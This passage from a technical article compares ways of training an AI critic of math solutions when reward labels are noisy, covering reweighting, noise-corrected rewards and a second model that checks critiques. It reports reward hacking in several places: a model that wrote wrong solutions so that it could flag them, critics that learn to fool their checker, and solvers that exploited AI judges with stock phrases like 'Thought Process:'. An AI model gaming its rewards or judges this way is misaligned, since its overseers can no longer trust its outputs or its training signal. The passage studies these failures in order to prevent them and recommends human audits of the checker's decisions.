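Yang and colleagues tried a simpler change: a reward of 0.8 for a correct flag and 0.6 for a correct pass, which lowers the flagging threshold to 43%. Their critic then flagged more right-answer solutions, though the paper again gives curves instead of final scores. The extra flags are the drawback, although some may be correct. If they fell at random on solutions with the MATH flaw rate of 18.8%, about four in five would be false alarms.

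A threshold of 43% makes little difference to errors the critic is sure of. In the balanced MATH set, a solution with an error has a wrong answer 84% of the time, so flagging it already earns more reward on average when the rewards are equal. With the stronger solver described earlier, which gets 90% of its answers right, only 37% of solutions with an error have a wrong answer, so even the 43% threshold is too high for flagging to be the better choice. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 would lower the threshold to 36%.

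Some errors would need a much larger reward for correct flags. If using a theorem without checking its conditions leads to a wrong answer only 20% of the time, the reward for a correct flag must be more than four times the reward for a correct pass. The critic would then get more reward on average by flagging any solution with more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer, including sound solutions it has trouble following. If the critic has solved the problem itself and confirmed that the answer is right, no ratio of rewards makes flagging the better choice.

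Standard GRPO can cancel out the effect of unequal rewards. Rewarding flags more heavily can also encourage a shortcut. Yang and colleagues trained a model only on critiques of solutions it generated during training, and it drifted into writing wrong solutions and flagging them all. Using a fixed set of solutions prevented this and gave much better results.

### Giving right-answer solutions less weight

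A developer could also give right-answer solutions less weight, since all the penalised flags occur there. Halving the weight of all of them lowers the threshold to 33%, just as halving the reward for a correct pass does, and also reduces the penalty for false alarms. Weighting adds something new only when it treats solutions that are likely to be flawed differently from the rest.

Yang and colleagues tried weights that instead stop the critic from favouring the more common verdict. The reward is 0.35/s for a correct pass and 0.35/(1 − s) for a correct flag, where s is the share of solutions with right answers. When s is 10%, these rewards are 3.5 and 0.39. Agreement with outcome labels reached 77.4%, slightly less than with one-to-one pairing. But when right answers are rare, the weights also multiply the reward for passing a flawed solution whose final answer is right.

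Difficulty is a better guide, because flaws are more common on problems the solver rarely gets right. The next table uses the worked example from the section on measuring flaw rates, scaled to 1,000 right-answer solutions. The last column assumes the developer pairs them with an equal number of wrong-answer solutions.

| Right-answer solutions kept | Number | Flawed | Flaw rate | True flags penalised |
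|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 165 | 16.5% | 14.2% |
| Solver's success rate at least 40% | 800 | 85 | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| Solver's success rate above 80% | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 4.8% |

The wrong-answer solutions should come from the same problems as the right-answer ones. If some come from harder problems, the critic can earn reward by flagging every solution to a hard problem without reading it. Under the strictest cut, collecting wrong answers from the same problems takes many samples, since a solver that succeeds 90% of the time needs about ten attempts to produce one. The critic would also get no practice on the harder problems, where flaws are most common.

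A gentler version keeps the hard problems but gives all their solutions, right and wrong, a smaller weight. The developer has to apply that weight after GRPO computes the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation would cancel a weight applied to the rewards.

### Correcting for known error rates

Statistics offers a correction for noisy labels that needs only their error rates. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, adapt it to reinforcement learning. Let ρ₊ be the probability that a bad output earns the reward and ρ₋ the probability that a good output does not. If r is the observed reward, 1 or 0, the corrected reward is

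**(r − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)**

If ρ₊ is 10% and ρ₋ is 20%, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. Good outputs receive the higher reward 80% of the time and bad outputs 10% of the time, so their corrected rewards average 1 and 0, respectively. The correction therefore recovers the true reward on average without identifying which individual rewards were wrong.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated a reward model's error rates by setting aside a fifth of the GSM8K training problems and changing numbers in half of the right answers, so that they knew which answers were wrong. One reward model accepted 2% of the wrong answers and rejected 39% of the right ones. Correcting for these rates raised a small Llama solver's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%, and a small Qwen solver's from 70.9% to 73.2%.

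These gains came from Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Standard GRPO cancels the correction because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undo any shift or rescaling. For standard GRPO, the method therefore divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without noise.

In one comparison, accuracy was 72.8% with the corrected reward and the ordinary division, against 76.5% with no correction. By the paper's algebra, those two rules give the same updates, so the difference is probably variation between runs. It is larger than several of the reported gains.

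The correction assumes that rewards flip at random, with one probability for outputs that are truly good and another for those that are not. The theory allows these rates to vary by prompt, but the experiments use the same pair for all prompts. A single pair cannot describe the errors in a critic's outcome label, which is always wrong on a flawed solution with a right answer.

If a developer knows that 18.8% of right-answer solutions are flawed and sets both error rates for right-answer solutions to 18.8%, the corrected reward is 1.30 for "no error" and −0.30 for "error". On a flawed solution, the correction therefore increases the wrong verdict's advantage over the right one from 1 to 1.6.

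At the Omni-MATH flaw rate of 51.8%, the result is worse because the denominator is −0.036. The correction therefore reverses the label on every right-answer solution and multiplies its effect by 28. The critic would earn the same large reward for flagging sound solutions as for flagging flawed ones. Here J, the measure of label quality that Rad and colleagues use, falls below zero, which El Mansouri and colleagues' method rules out. For a solution known to be flawed, the correct rates are both 100%, which reverses its label. But a developer who knows which solutions are flawed no longer needs a statistical correction.

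Experiments with solvers support this objection. Zhu and Kang found that existing algorithmic fixes did about as well as basic GRPO when the answer keys were truly wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that one correction failed when the wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates.

### Checking the critique itself

A flag is true only if the error it reports is real, so a developer can have a second model check the reported error. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic of proofs this way. The critic lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended only on how close this score was to a mathematician's, so it could get full reward for the right score even if it had invented the errors it listed.

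To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the critiques, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It assesses whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, those quality grades came from the meta-verifier, and the critic had been trained to earn high grades from it.

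Multiplying would not rescue a penalised flag. If the outcome label gives a true flag 0, a perfect grade for the critique leaves it at 0. Shao and colleagues avoided the problem because their proof scores came from experts. Their method for labelling new proofs is more useful here, since it needs no answer key:

1. The critic writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports an error several times, and a majority has to confirm the error.
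3. If enough of the critiques giving the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique contains a confirmed error, the proof gets full marks. Any remaining proof goes to a human expert or out of the dataset.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in quality checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. It relies on a reported error being easier to confirm than to find. In the |x| example, the checker only has to confirm that 13 − 3 is 10.

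A developer with outcome labels could apply the same idea during training to solutions with right answers. If any critique in a group reports an error that the checker confirms, the solution counts as flawed for the whole group. Flags then earn 0.7 and passes earn 0, so the update favours the true flags. If confirmed flags were rewarded but passes kept their reward, every critique in the group would earn 0.7 and the model would learn nothing.

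How well this works depends on both models. Suppose 188 of 1,000 right-answer solutions are flawed. Each critique has a 20% chance of flagging a flawed solution and a 10% chance of flagging a sound one, and the checker confirms 80% of correct flags and 5% of false ones. If these events are independent, groups of eight critiques give the following results.

| Rule | Flawed solutions relabelled | Sound solutions relabelled | Wrong labels left |
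|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels only | 0 | 0 | 188 |
| One confirmed flag | 141 | 32 | 79 |
| Two confirmed flags | 70 | 1 | 119 |

The single-flag rule removes more wrong labels here, while the two-flag rule almost never teaches the critic to flag sound reasoning. Neither rule helps with kinds of error the critic has already stopped reporting, so a developer should introduce the checker early in training. In practice the events won't be independent, because critiques of one solution tend to repeat the same mistake and the checker may accept it each time.

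The checker only has to read flags on solutions with right answers, which limits the extra computation. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar saving in solver training, where a small model called TinyV checks answers only when the rule-based checker rejects them. TinyV improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. When a critique includes a calculation, such as substituting −5 into the original equation, a program can do the checking instead.

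The main danger is that the critic learns to write critiques the checker accepts, whether or not the errors are real. Solvers have exploited AI judges in this way. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge tended to approve stock openings, and 94% of a solver's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Further training can make a judge more resistant to known tricks. In another experiment, such training cut the average number of wrongly accepted outputs per run from 655 to 42, but a new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. People should therefore audit a sample of confirmed flags throughout training.

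### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Needs | Fixes | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a right revision | A solver to revise each solution | Verdicts that are right by luck; shrinks the penalty on a true flag | Pays false alarms equally; GRPO may restore the full penalty |
| Larger reward for correct flags | Two chosen reward values | Makes flagging pay at a lower chance of a wrong answer | More false alarms; no help when the critic knows the answer is right |
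| Less weight on right answers to hard problems | Flaw rates by difficulty | Reduces the influence of wrong labels | Less practice on hard problems; flagging by difficulty if the data are unbalanced |
| Statistical correction | Error rates from a checked sample | Random label errors | Strengthens the wrong push on flawed solutions |
| Second checker for critiques | A model or program that can confirm a reported error | Rewards true flags and withdraws the reward for missing the error | The critic may learn to fool the checker; no help with errors it never reports |
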